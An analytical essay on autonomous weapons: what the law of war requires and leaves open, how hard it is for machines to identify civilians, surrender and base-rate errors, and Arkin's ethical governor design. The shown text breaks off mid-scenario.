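# Ethical Constraints in Autonomous Weapons and the Morality of Holding Fire

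## Autonomous weapons and what the law of war asks of them

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors and software determine what it strikes and when. The definition includes some very simple devices, such as a landmine, which a footstep sets off without anyone choosing the victim. It also includes a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles on its own, and a small drone with a camera, a cheap computer and software that recognises a few kinds of object.

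Armies have used simple autonomous weapons for decades. Autonomous drones are newer, and they have intensified an old worry that a machine will kill people whom the law protects. One response is to build rules into the weapon that stop it from firing at civilians. But such a weapon may also hold its fire when it should shoot, and people may die as a result. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how parties to an armed conflict may fight. It covers wrongful firing in detail but contains very little on wrongful restraint.

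### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of war, describes how these weapons work. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and the system checks the readings against a "target profile", a generalised description of the kind of thing to attack. A match triggers the strike. The person who launched the weapon therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object it will hit, or exactly where and when. This process does not require artificial intelligence, though newer systems use it.

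The American military's policy on such weapons uses almost the same wording, as Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* notes, and the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) works with a similar definition. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) record the complaint that the American version is too broad, since it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. They would prefer regulators to consider whether a system depends on machine learning and has some part in decisions about lethal force, even as an adviser. Their test is sensible if the main concern is unreliable software, but the older definition is more useful for judging the morality of firing and holding fire, because it depends on whether a person chose the specific target.

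A remotely piloted drone falls outside this definition because an operator picks the target and fires. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) points out that this is true even when software helps to navigate or identify objects. A drone with "last-mile autonomy" also falls outside it, because the operator designates the target and the software only keeps the drone locked on for the final seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link. Hindustan Times reports that Russia and Ukraine both routinely use such drones.

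Other systems help choose targets but do not fire. Press investigations have described Lavender, an Israeli system, as software that generates and ranks human targets for an officer to approve. The Israel Defense Forces reject that account and call Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Even on the press account, it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has to approve each target. A long list and little time may weaken that check, but that is a separate question. An autonomous weapon both picks the target, as a recommending system does, and strikes it, as a piloted drone does, without a person approving the strike.

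Most autonomous weapons in service attack objects rather than people. According to the ICRC, their usual targets are missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians, and an operator supervises nearly all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Israel's Harpy, in service since at least the 1990s, is an early example. It attacks radars whose locations are unknown at launch, as Amir (2026) explains in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*.

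Autonomy has gone further in the war in Ukraine. Russia's V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to crash into. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, Russia has used the V2U in combat since February 2025 and has spent months testing its ability to find its own targets. Ukraine has tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, and Tom's Hardware adds that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

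The best-documented case is a strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the *New York Times* investigated and Hindustan Times summarises. Russian operators launched about half a dozen small Molniya drones towards a petrol station 14 km from the front, with no radio link back. On the approach, one drone's software selected a target, most likely the propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three of them. Investigators could reconstruct this because the onboard computer was unencrypted, so they could read which classes of object the code was meant to attack.

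According to McAuliffe (2026) in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, people chose the petrol station and software chose the aim point. No person designated the particular object, which seems to be enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. The strike is weaker evidence about machine recognition than the headlines suggest. The three people died because the drone failed to clear a building, and nothing in the reports indicates that the software mistook them for anything. The target class is more revealing, because the law treats a propane tank that supplies an army very differently from one that heats a school, even though the two look the same.

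### A truck on the road to a village

In a simpler case, a commander orders an armed drone to strike a truck carrying four people along the road to a village. The order describes the truck. Jamming then cuts the radio link, so the drone's software alone must determine whether the truck now in view is the right one and whether its passengers are who the commander thought they were. If they are enemy fighters, they will drive on and kill 20 villagers. If not, they are civilians, perhaps a family fleeing the front. The road is otherwise empty, and only the drone can stop the truck in time.

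The case is artificial in one respect, because real commanders never reliably know that exactly 20 people will die if they wait. The truck is realistic, though. The ICRC warns that a weapon built to hit utility trucks that soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

### Which attacks the law forbids

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though governments will discuss in Geneva in November 2026 whether to negotiate one. Existing law applies to them as it does to other weapons. The rules that apply to the truck are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The ICRC also considers the core of these rules customary law, which binds states that never joined the treaty.

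Under the basic rule of distinction in Article 48, parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. For the truck, this requires separate judgements about the passengers and the vehicle. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The ICRC notes that a civilian truck requisitioned to take soldiers to the front qualifies only while the army is using it that way. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The status of both the truck and its driver may therefore change within a day.

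If the camera shows little more than four figures in a truck, it may be unclear whether they are civilians. When there is doubt, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as civilians. Article 52 sets a matching presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. The Protocol does not quantify "doubt". The ICRC reads the rule as requiring a judgement about whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack, which suggests that the required confidence lies somewhere in the wide range between a hunch and certainty.

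Article 41 also protects anyone, including a fighter, who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. People are hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, have clearly expressed an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or too badly hurt to defend themselves, provided they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. If a first missile overturns the truck and leaves the four fighters unconscious in the ditch, firing a second missile at them is unlawful. The article covers both people whom the attacker recognises as hors de combat and those whom the attacker should have recognised as such in the circumstances.

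The rule of proportionality applies when civilians are near a lawful target. Article 51 bans an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". On the empty road, no civilians are at risk, so the rule does not prevent the attack. If a farmer and his children are beside the truck, the attacker has to weigh their likely deaths against the military value of stopping four fighters. The article provides no method for comparing the two. It is also unclear from the text whether saving the 20 villagers counts as part of the military advantage, even though that is the main reason anyone would want to fire.

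Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose means and methods that minimize incidental civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This last duty is clear enough with a piloted drone, because the operator can hold fire if she sees a child climb down from the targeted truck.

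With the radio link gone, nobody can see the child and call off the strike. The ICRC holds that the legal duties still rest with people. In its view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike it might make, over the whole area and period of its operation, would be lawful. The ICRC concludes that commanders can meet this demanding standard only under tight limits on targets, places and times. Another response is to have the weapon itself call off attacks. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), considers a missile that aborts its mission when it detects people near the target. The paper is a personal essay by Mark Gubrud, which the group has not endorsed. Gubrud concedes that even an imperfect ability of this kind looks like an improvement from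 the standpoint of the law, but he writes that "the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill".

### What the law leaves open

All of these rules forbid attacks or attach conditions to them. They permit an attack that meets the conditions, but none of them obliges anyone to attack a lawful target. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and holding fire is not an act of violence. Article 58 calls for each party to protect civilians under its own control, but it does not impose a duty to shoot. The steps it names are moving civilians away from military objectives, keeping such objectives out of densely populated areas, and taking other necessary precautions.

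A commander who lets the four fighters drive past has not broken any of the articles above, though he may well be disobeying an order or breaching the rules of engagement, which are a military's own instructions on when its forces may or must use force. The fighters break Article 51 when they kill the villagers, and they are legally responsible for that crime.

The truck case has four possible outcomes, since the drone either fires or holds and the four passengers either are fighters or are not.

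| | The four are fighters | The four are civilians |
|---|---|---|
| The drone fires | Lawful strike: four fighters die, the villagers live | False engagement: four civilians die |
| The drone holds fire | Missed engagement: 20 villagers die | Correct restraint: nobody dies |

A false engagement is an attack on a protected person or object. A missed engagement is holding fire when an attack would have been lawful and would have prevented serious harm. Letting fighters pass on their way home to sleep might forgo a military advantage, but it would not be a missed engagement, because attacking them would not have prevented serious harm.

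Both terms describe what happened, not whether anyone was at fault. An attacker who took every feasible precaution and still killed a family has made a false engagement, but may well not have broken Article 57, which requires feasible precautions. Conversely, someone who fires at an unidentified truck without checking has made an unlawful decision, even if the result is good because the strike turns out to have hit four fighters.

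Three questions follow. Can engineers give autonomous weapons rules that keep them from attacking civilians? Can a weapon's failure to fire be morally wrong? And is killing people by firing morally different from letting people die by holding fire?

The three are closely connected, as any actual rule shows. Suppose the drone has a constraint, a built-in rule that blocks or requires an attack under stated conditions. This one blocks fire unless the camera has detected weapons in the truck. The constraint saves the family, but it also lets through four fighters who have laid their rifles under a tarpaulin, and 20 villagers die. Unless the sensors can distinguish fighters from civilians perfectly, a constraint that prevents false engagements will cause some missed ones, and a stricter constraint will generally cause more. If a missed engagement is never a wrong, these misses don't count morally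 against the constraint, and designers may as well make it as strict as they can. But if letting 20 people die is as bad as killing them, a strict constraint could do more harm than it prevents.

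## Whether a machine can tell a civilian from a combatant

A constraint that blocks fire on civilians works only if the weapon can tell who is a civilian. This involves three separate tasks. The weapon has to recognise objects, such as a tank or a rifle. It has to judge a person's legal status, such as soldier, medic or civilian. It also has to judge conduct, because a civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains protection by surrendering.

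Software is strongest at recognising objects, as even critics of autonomous weapons tend to accept. Sparrow (2015), a philosopher who helped to found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, grants in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that systems of that time could already tell a tank from a civilian car or truck. He writes that submarines, warships and radars are even easier to recognise, and that every ship has its own acoustic profile. He also suggests that a weapon might find enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

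A weapon that identifies combatants by their guns would also pick out a farmer with a rifle. It would recognise the man and the gun correctly but be wrong about the man's status. The legal scholar Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), points out that an enemy soldier in uniform is a lawful target at any time and place unless he is out of the fight, so in a war between states it is usually enough to recognise the uniform. But an army medic wears the same uniform as a rifleman, and the red cross that marks her as off limits may be facing away from the camera. In many wars, the fighters wear no uniform, so a weapon has little to go on except what people are doing.

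### A farmer with a rifle and a driver with ammunition

Melzer (2009), in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, explains in detail when civilians lose their protection from attack because of their conduct. The ICRC adopted the guidance after consulting experts from 2003 to 2008. An act must meet all three of the guidance's tests to count as direct participation.

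An act reaches the threshold of harm if it is likely to damage the military operations or capacity of a party to the conflict, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects from direct attack. It satisfies direct causation if it would cause the harm in a single causal step, or if it is an integral part of a coordinated operation that would. It has a belligerent nexus if it is designed to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

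A farmer who carries a rifle to keep wild dogs off his sheep is unlikely to cause the relevant kind of harm, so he does not reach the threshold. If soldiers come to loot his house and he shoots at them, he directly causes serious harm, but the ICRC holds that self-defence against unlawful violence has no belligerent nexus. Otherwise, looters could make their unlawful attack lawful just by provoking someone to resist. If the farmer fires on a passing patrol to help the insurgents, he meets all three tests and becomes a lawful target while he is doing it.

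Whether a civilian driving an ammunition truck is taking a direct part in hostilities depends mostly on causation. If he is delivering shells to guns in action at the front, he almost certainly is, because the delivery is part of the combat. Driving the same shells from a factory to a port is too remote from any particular attack to count. The truck is still a military objective, so an attacker may strike it but must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging proportionality.

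| Case | The civilian's position | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer carries a rifle to guard sheep | Keeps protection | No threshold of harm |
| Farmer shoots at soldiers looting his house | Keeps protection | No belligerent nexus |
| Farmer fires on a patrol to help insurgents | Loses protection during the act | Passes all three tests |
| Driver takes ammunition from factory to port | Keeps protection, though the truck is a lawful target | No direct causation |
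| Driver takes ammunition to guns in action | Almost certainly loses protection during the act | Passes all three tests |
| Driver does not know that his load hides a bomb | Keeps protection | Not acting in any meaningful sense |

A camera could record the same rifle in all three of the farmer's cases and the same truck in all three of the driver's. Location is also of limited help. According to the ICRC, someone who brings food to troops in the middle of a battle contributes only indirectly, while a specialist who steers an armed drone from far away takes a direct part in the fighting.

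Critics often say machines will fail here because they cannot read minds. Heller cites Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, which holds that a weapon would need to understand people's emotions to assess their intentions. He replies that the tests are mostly objective, and the guidance supports him. Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose the act itself displays, and generally not on the person's private motives. But a drone overhead for ten minutes may have no way to find out even objective facts, such as whether the soldiers at the farm were looting or where the shells are going.

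The guidance also distinguishes civilians who occasionally join in the fighting from members of organised armed groups who have a "continuous combat function", a lasting role as fighters. People with such a role remain lawful targets between battles. If the four people in the truck have it, the drone may attack them on the road. If they are villagers who have sometimes taken up arms, they lose protection only while committing specific hostile acts. The ICRC says it drew this line partly because soldiers themselves could not reliably determine who had fought repeatedly and meant to do so again.

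Lawyers disagree about the tests too. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, objects that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity, and so counts too few acts as direct participation. The experts the ICRC consulted also disagreed about whether building improvised bombs or volunteering as a human shield could count. This is a problem for engineers because they train classifiers on examples with correct labels, and there is no agreed label for cases like these.

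### Recognising surrender

Surrender involves the opposite change, from lawful target to protected person. Sparrow thinks that detecting surrender will be much harder for a weapon than detecting a tank. The weapon has to recognise what a person is doing as well as what he is, for instance that he has dropped his rifle, left cover and raised his hands. The signals also vary between countries and types of unit, so Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender is a matter of recognising intentions. He identifies three: the fighter intends to stop fighting and put himself in the enemy's hands, to signal this, and to make the signal so plain that it would be negligent or unreasonable to miss it.

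A surrender may also be a trick. False surrender is the standard example of perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in the protections of the law in order to betray it. Suppose the four fighters notice the drone, stop the truck and climb out with their hands up. If the drone moves on whenever it detects raised hands, they will be free to continue to the village. Sparrow therefore argues that a weapon would need to tell real surrenders from feigned ones, which is much harder than recognising the signal.

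Even an honest surrender to a drone is awkward, because the drone cannot take prisoners. Sparrow notes that people who surrender to a machine would be entitled to rejoin the war after a reasonable time if no unit is near enough to collect them. Armies might then suspect every surrender to a machine, which he thinks would be disastrous.

Heller argues that Article 41 depends on what the fighter does, so the weapon doesn't have to detect an intention. The ICRC's commentary on the article lists a few recognised signals of surrender: soldiers lay down their arms and raise their hands, or come out of shelter under a white flag; aircrew waggle their wings; and a ship lowers its flag. Anyone who gives such a signal is protected, even if the enemy suspects a trick. A fighter who wants to surrender but gives no sign is still a lawful target. Heller therefore sees surrender as another recognition task,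 in which the weapon has to identify a few gestures instead of uniforms.

The two also disagree about suspected fake surrenders. Sparrow thinks soldiers may sometimes attack people who appear to be surrendering, if it is reasonable to conclude that they are faking. Heller holds that protection lasts until the person does something hostile, such as reaching for a rifle. The wording of Article 41 seems to support Heller, since it withdraws protection for a hostile act or an attempt to escape and does not mention suspicion. His reading also makes the drone's job simpler. It could hold fire while the four stand in the road without having to determine what they are planning, but it would have to stay and watch in case they get back into the truck.

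Recognising a surrender remains a significant problem of perception. Fighters may raise their hands at dusk, behind a windscreen or in a cloud of dust. A thermal camera does not register colour, so a white flag may look like any other piece of cloth.

Sparrow considers several ways around the problem. A weapon could ask a person for permission before each attack, but it would then be useless without a radio link, and it would not be autonomous while operating this way. It would also have to ask every time, because if it asked only when it detected a possible surrender, it would still attack people whose surrender it had missed. Alternatively, the weapon could attack only people who are firing their weapons, since they clearly have not surrendered. Sparrow expects enemy troops to stop firing whenever such a weapon is near, which they may lawfully do. This rule would also prevent an attack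 on the truck, because nobody in it is shooting yet.

Recognizing surrender is less of a problem for a weapon that strikes soon after launch. The person who launches it can check beforehand whether the target has surrendered, and Sparrow accepts that the weapon's inability to recognize surrender may then not rule out its use. It is much less plausible that a check before launch is enough for a drone that circles for hours and picks its own target.

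### How often a flag is right

A classifier can identify most trucks correctly and still be wrong most of the time when it flags one as a combatant's, because civilians usually far outnumber combatants.

Suppose that 1,000 trucks use the road to the village and one in 50 carries fighters. That makes 20 trucks with fighters and 980 with civilians. The drone's classifier flags 95% of the fighters' trucks and wrongly flags 5% of the civilians'. It therefore flags 19 of the 20 trucks with fighters, but also 49 of the 980 with civilians. Of the 68 flagged trucks, only 19 carry fighters, so a flag is right 28% of the time. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a truck carries fighters once the classifier has flagged it:

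(0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.019 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.28

A manufacturer could truthfully describe this classifier as 95% accurate. Most of its flags on this road are still wrong, because a 5% error rate among 980 civilian trucks produces more false flags than there are trucks carrying fighters. If half the trucks carried fighters, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be right. To match that with one truck in 50, it could wrongly flag no more than one of the 980 civilian trucks, an error rate of about 0.1%.

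In the running example, the commander's order describes the truck, which helps only as far as the description narrows the choice. If ten trucks on the road fit the description and one of them is the target, a flag from this classifier is right about 68% of the time.

A second sensor can help too. Suppose the drone checks each of the 68 flagged trucks with a radar that has the same error rates as the camera. If the two make their mistakes independently, the radar will also flag about 18 trucks carrying fighters and two or three carrying civilians, so about 88% of the trucks flagged by both sensors carry fighters. But independence is an optimistic assumption, because a bundle of long tools under a blanket could fool both sensors for the same reason.

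The share of trucks that carry fighters is uncertain and can change quickly. When an offensive begins, families flee along the same roads that fighters use. A weapon tested on last month's traffic could become much less reliable within a day, with no change to its software.

### Published accuracy figures

Calculations like this need separate error rates for fighters and civilians, measured in battlefield-like conditions. The figures in Heller's article don't provide them. He cites a system from the Chinese company Malong Technologies that sorts photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into 1,000 categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as people achieve. He also cites a Patriot One security product that recognises certain weapons, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, with nearly 95% certainty. Both are older commercial products. Sorting shop photographs of jackets is a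 poor test of whether a system can identify a man in a dusty truck who may be trying to hide, and neither figure gives the rate of false alarms among unarmed civilians.

The best-known figure from an actual war concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that recommends targets. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers were reported in *+972 Magazine* as saying that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that a check of several hundred names found about 90% correct, and that the army then let officers rely on the list with very little further checking. The Israel Defense Forces dispute this account.

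If the report is right, the 90%, like the 28% in the truck example, is the share of flags that are correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been marked by mistake. The figure does not measure how many militants the system missed. A name counted as "correct" if the person had a connection to an armed group, which is a looser standard than a continuous combat function.

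Wrongful strikes, like the one in Zaporizhzhia, are also hard to use as evidence about recognition until someone establishes which step failed. Likewise, the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is evidence about autonomous weapons only if software picked the target and no person approved it.

### Applying the rules

Better sensors would reduce these errors, but a weapon also has to apply the law to what it has recognised. Schieman (2022), in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that this is harder than it looks, because people follow rules so easily that they overlook how much skill it takes. Schieman, who teaches at the United States Military Academy, describes three obstacles. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.)

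One difficulty is that rules vary widely. A computer command is completely specific, such as "if the value is 1, write 0", while a moral rule such as "treat people with respect" is very general and covers countless situations. Laws fall at many points in between, and they may forbid, require or merely permit an action. A ban on attacking anyone with raised hands could come fairly close to a computer command, but the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians could not.

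Another obstacle is semantic variation, where the same word can mean different things in different settings. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Schieman observes that how much this rule requires depends on how strictly one reads "reasonable". Research on ordinary usage suggests that people tie the word to social norms, which differ between communities. A programmer who replaces "reasonable" with a number is deciding a legal question that the treaty left open.

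He also points to what he calls global reasoning, the need to apply many rules together. In some counter-insurgency campaigns, soldiers were allowed to fire on unmarked civilian vehicles even when they seemed to be carrying away the wounded, because fighters used similar vehicles to recover weapons. The Geneva Conventions protect vehicles marked with the red cross for the sake of the wounded inside, and an unmarked vehicle may serve the same purpose. If one of the four people in the truck is lying under a blanket with a bandaged leg, the drone would have to apply the rules on medical transport, wounded fighters and doubtful status together with its own side's rules of engagement.

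Schieman worries that a weapon trained on many examples of lawful and unlawful attacks, without a written rule, would learn only something close to the law. It might learn not to attack civilians in the kinds of situation its training covered, whereas the law forbids it in every situation. Nobody could be sure which rule it had learned, because nobody can see how a trained network reaches its output. He still has some sympathy with the view that a weapon does not have to understand the law as long as it behaves lawfully, and he agrees that such machines could leave everyone better off than human soldiers do.

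He adds that such networks are brittle and perform poorly on cases unlike their training data. This describes the technology of the time, and he allows that larger networks may develop unexpected abilities. The difficulty of checking what a network has learned is the more lasting problem, because a network can do well on familiar cases and still have learned a rule that fails on unfamiliar ones.

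### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Heller's main reply to arguments like these is that they compare machines with an imagined soldier who perceives accurately, reasons calmly and does what he has decided to do. Heller argues that decades of psychological research show how biases, fear, anger and physical limits distort people's judgement, above all in combat. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) also rejects the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets, and presents them as a step towards less brutal warfare.

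Heller tests the point on a case from Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting. The group argues that a human soldier would understand the scene, while a machine might detect only two armed people and a third running at it. Heller thinks a machine could often recognise the toys or translate what the mother is shouting. He concedes that if the guns look real and her words are unclear, a person is better able to understand that the children are playing.

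Then he makes the soldier more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has just seen a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the children are 15 years old. Such a soldier may well shoot. A machine has no fear of death, so it could also wait for more information before firing. The truck example complicates this last advantage a little, because there the villagers, not the machine, bear the risk of waiting.

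The comparison still requires choosing which soldiers to use as the standard. Sparrow distinguishes three levels of reliability that a weapon might have to match in recognising surrender: what soldiers actually achieve, what they would achieve if they made every reasonable effort, and near perfection. He says people who judge the rules of war by their results should accept the lowest standard, since a weapon that meets it will do no more harm than the soldiers it replaces, while people who think surrendered fighters have a right not to be attacked should demand at least the middle one. Sparrow does not choose between them.

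Heller's criticism of the idealised soldier is convincing, but it does not show that machines are better. That depends on how often soldiers and machines make mistakes in the same conditions, and on the pattern of those mistakes. An exhausted recruit makes a mistake at one checkpoint, but a software fault in 1,000 drones could repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise.

The five online studies in *What I don't know can hurt you* (Danielson, Conway and Vonasch, 2024) give some idea of how people treat someone whose status they do not know. The 2,204 participants were all members of the public. In the basic story, an American pilot in Iraq has followed an Islamic State (ISIS) chemical weapons maker to a farmhouse where someone else is already present. The pilot can fire a missile and kill both people, or let both live.

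The first study, which the researchers ran in 2016 with 464 Americans, varied the identity of the second person. When he was another ISIS soldier, 77.9% of participants said the pilot should fire. When he was an innocent farmer, 24.2% did, and when the story gave no information about him, 58.5% did. Participants also rated the unidentified person as more deserving of death than any bystander except the ISIS soldier. A repeat with 271 Americans in 2020 produced a similar pattern, with 49% in favour of firing on the unidentified person.

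A participant could vote to fire while believing that the stranger was a civilian, because the weapons maker is a lawful target and stopping him might seem to justify a civilian death. So the researchers asked 93 more people whether they thought the stranger belonged to ISIS. Of these, 61% said yes, and the group's average estimate of the probability was 58%. The average was 71% among those who wanted the pilot to fire and 46% among those who did not. It is unclear whether the suspicion or the wish to fire came first.

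Danielson and colleagues treat 50% as the answer an unbiased person would give. This is questionable, because the right answer depends on what share of the people in such farmhouses belong to ISIS, which participants were not told. Even so, most participants did not apply the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt.

In the second study, 297 Americans read a stated probability, from 0% to 100%, that the stranger was in ISIS. Support for firing rose with the probability. When the probability was 50%, support was about 40%, lower than in either group that had no information. People who would otherwise rely on suspicion may therefore be less willing to fire when they are given a probability. The comparison is rough, though, because the target in this version was an ISIS leader instead of a weapons maker.

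The third study, with 203 Americans, set the same story in a war between two invented countries. The results did not differ significantly from those for the ISIS version, which suggests that loyalty to one's own side does not explain them. In the fourth, 579 Americans read about a bystander who was a reporter, either Iraqi or Swedish, and either a supporter of ISIS or not. The reporter's support for ISIS affected their answers, but nationality did not. Participants' belief in "total war", the view that civilians and cities are legitimate targets, also had an effect.

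The last study repeated the first with 297 people in the United Kingdom but did not replicate its main result. Only 32.5% wanted the pilot to fire when the bystander was unidentified, which was not significantly more than for the other civilian bystanders. The British participants still rated the unidentified bystander as more deserving of death than the known civilians, at 2.2 versus 1.3 on a seven-point scale.

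The participants were civilians answering questions at a computer, in no danger and with no training in the law of war, so the percentages do not measure soldiers' error rates. The results do support Heller's suspicion that people are poor at giving strangers the benefit of the doubt. A weapon trained on past human decisions about whom to attack may also learn to treat unidentified people as enemies, even though nobody wrote such a rule.

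## Two designs for ethical rules inside a weapon

Even a weapon that recognised every person and object correctly would need rules for when to fire. Two published designs differ greatly in how many rules they include. The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology built the ethical governor, software that checks every lethal action a robot proposes against rules that forbid some attacks and require others. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose minimal constraints, or MinAI, which can only call off an attack, and only when the weapon detects something on a short list of protected targets.

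Arkin started from a low opinion of how people behave in battle. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About 10% of the soldiers and marines reported that they had mistreated noncombatants, for instance by kicking them or destroying their property unnecessarily, and 17% agreed with treating all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin expects robots to behave better than this, though not perfectly. Whether they would depends on their design.

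### How the ethical governor works

A robot's control software turns sensor readings into proposed actions, such as turning left or releasing a missile. The governor sits between this software and the actuators, the parts that carry out the actions. Arkin took the name from the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor lets it through, changes how the robot will carry it out, or blocks it. Formally, no response ρ that reaches the actuators may belong to the set of lethal responses that the encoded rules define as unethical.

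The prototype stores each rule, or constraint, as a record with several fields. The type field marks the constraint as a prohibition or an obligation, and the origin field records whether it comes from the law of war or the rules of engagement. Other fields switch the constraint on or off for a mission, assign it to a class such as proportionality, and describe it in ordinary language so that an operator can find out why an attack did not go ahead. The logical form field holds the condition that the software evaluates. For the rule on cultural property, the condition amounts to "the target is identified and the target is near a cultural landmark". The prohibition applies if both parts are true.

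One database holds the law of war, which rarely changes, and another holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Either database can contain prohibitions, but only the second can contain obligations. The articles of Additional Protocol I that apply to the truck are consistent with this, since they restrict attacks but never oblige anyone to fire.

The governor also needs a description of the scene. The perception system gives each possible target a class p, such as combatant, and a certainty λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each class. If the threshold for combatants is 0.95 and the camera's result for the four people in the truck is (combatant, 0.9), the governor blocks the attack, though the drone could fly lower for a better look. If λ were 0.96, the governor would record as fact that the drone had identified its target, and the remaining doubt would not affect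 any later rule.

The certainty value is only as accurate as the system that produces it. A classifier that doesn't account for how few trucks carry fighters could report 0.96 when the real chance is closer to the 28% in the earlier example, and the governor has no independent way to detect the error.

The governor lets an attack go ahead only if it passes these checks, in this order:

1. Someone has authorised the robot to use lethal force, there is a military need for it, and a person has accepted responsibility.
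2. The certainty for the target reaches the threshold.
3. No active prohibition applies. A single one is enough to block the attack.
4. At least one active obligation applies.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected harm within the limit for this target.

If an attack is prohibited because the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the target as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. If an attack is prohibited for any other reason, the governor reports which constraint was responsible, so that the planning software or a commander can look for another course of action.

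### Choosing a weapon and a release point

The fifth check draws on the principle of double intention, which the political philosopher Michael Walzer set out in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). It revises the older doctrine of double effect, which allows a person to cause a foreseen harm if the act is legitimate in itself, the harm is neither the goal nor a means to it, and the good effect is important enough to make up for the harm. Walzer thought this demanded too little, because an attacker with an important target could satisfy it without trying to spare civilians, as long as he did not aim to kill them.

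Under double intention, the attacker must also try to reduce the harm he foresees, and accept some risk to himself in doing so. For example, soldiers about to throw a grenade into a cellar should shout a warning first in case a family is sheltering there, even though the warning also helps any fighters inside.

The governor turns this principle into a search. It starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and considers every release point from which that weapon would do so. It discards any point that would breach a prohibition. For each remaining point, it estimates the total "carnage", which covers damage to buildings and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces. It then keeps the point with the lowest total. If even this point would cause too much harm, or if every point breaches a prohibition, the governor repeats the search with the next most effective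 weapon. If no weapons are left, it blocks the attack.

How much harm is too much depends on the target's military necessity, which the prototype rates from 1 to 5:

| Military necessity of the target | Greatest collateral damage the governor accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

These limits are hypothetical values for a demonstration. The table has the right general form for proportionality because it accepts more harm for a more important target. But at level 5 it allows "high" harm, its top category, so it sets no limit and only the prohibitions still protect civilians. Whoever rates a target as 5 has therefore made most of the proportionality judgement.

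The search also implements only part of Walzer's principle. It finds the least harmful release point for each weapon it considers, but it stops at the first weapon that comes within the limit, even if a weaker one would kill fewer people. A robot has no life to risk for the sake of civilians, but its commanders could still sacrifice some chance of destroying the target. The search reduces that chance only when the limit requires it.

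### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and his students demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation. An unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs flies a set route over two "kill zones", the only areas where it may attack. All the targets have a military necessity of 2, so the governor allows only low collateral damage. The control software proposes an attack on every enemy target it identifies, so any restraint has to come from the governor.

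In one scenario, the aircraft finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside the first kill zone. The control software proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is identified, is a group of soldiers and is inside the kill zone. It also records that the target is near a cultural landmark, because the mission data list the cemetery as one. This triggers the prohibition on attacks near cultural property, and the governor suppresses the attack.

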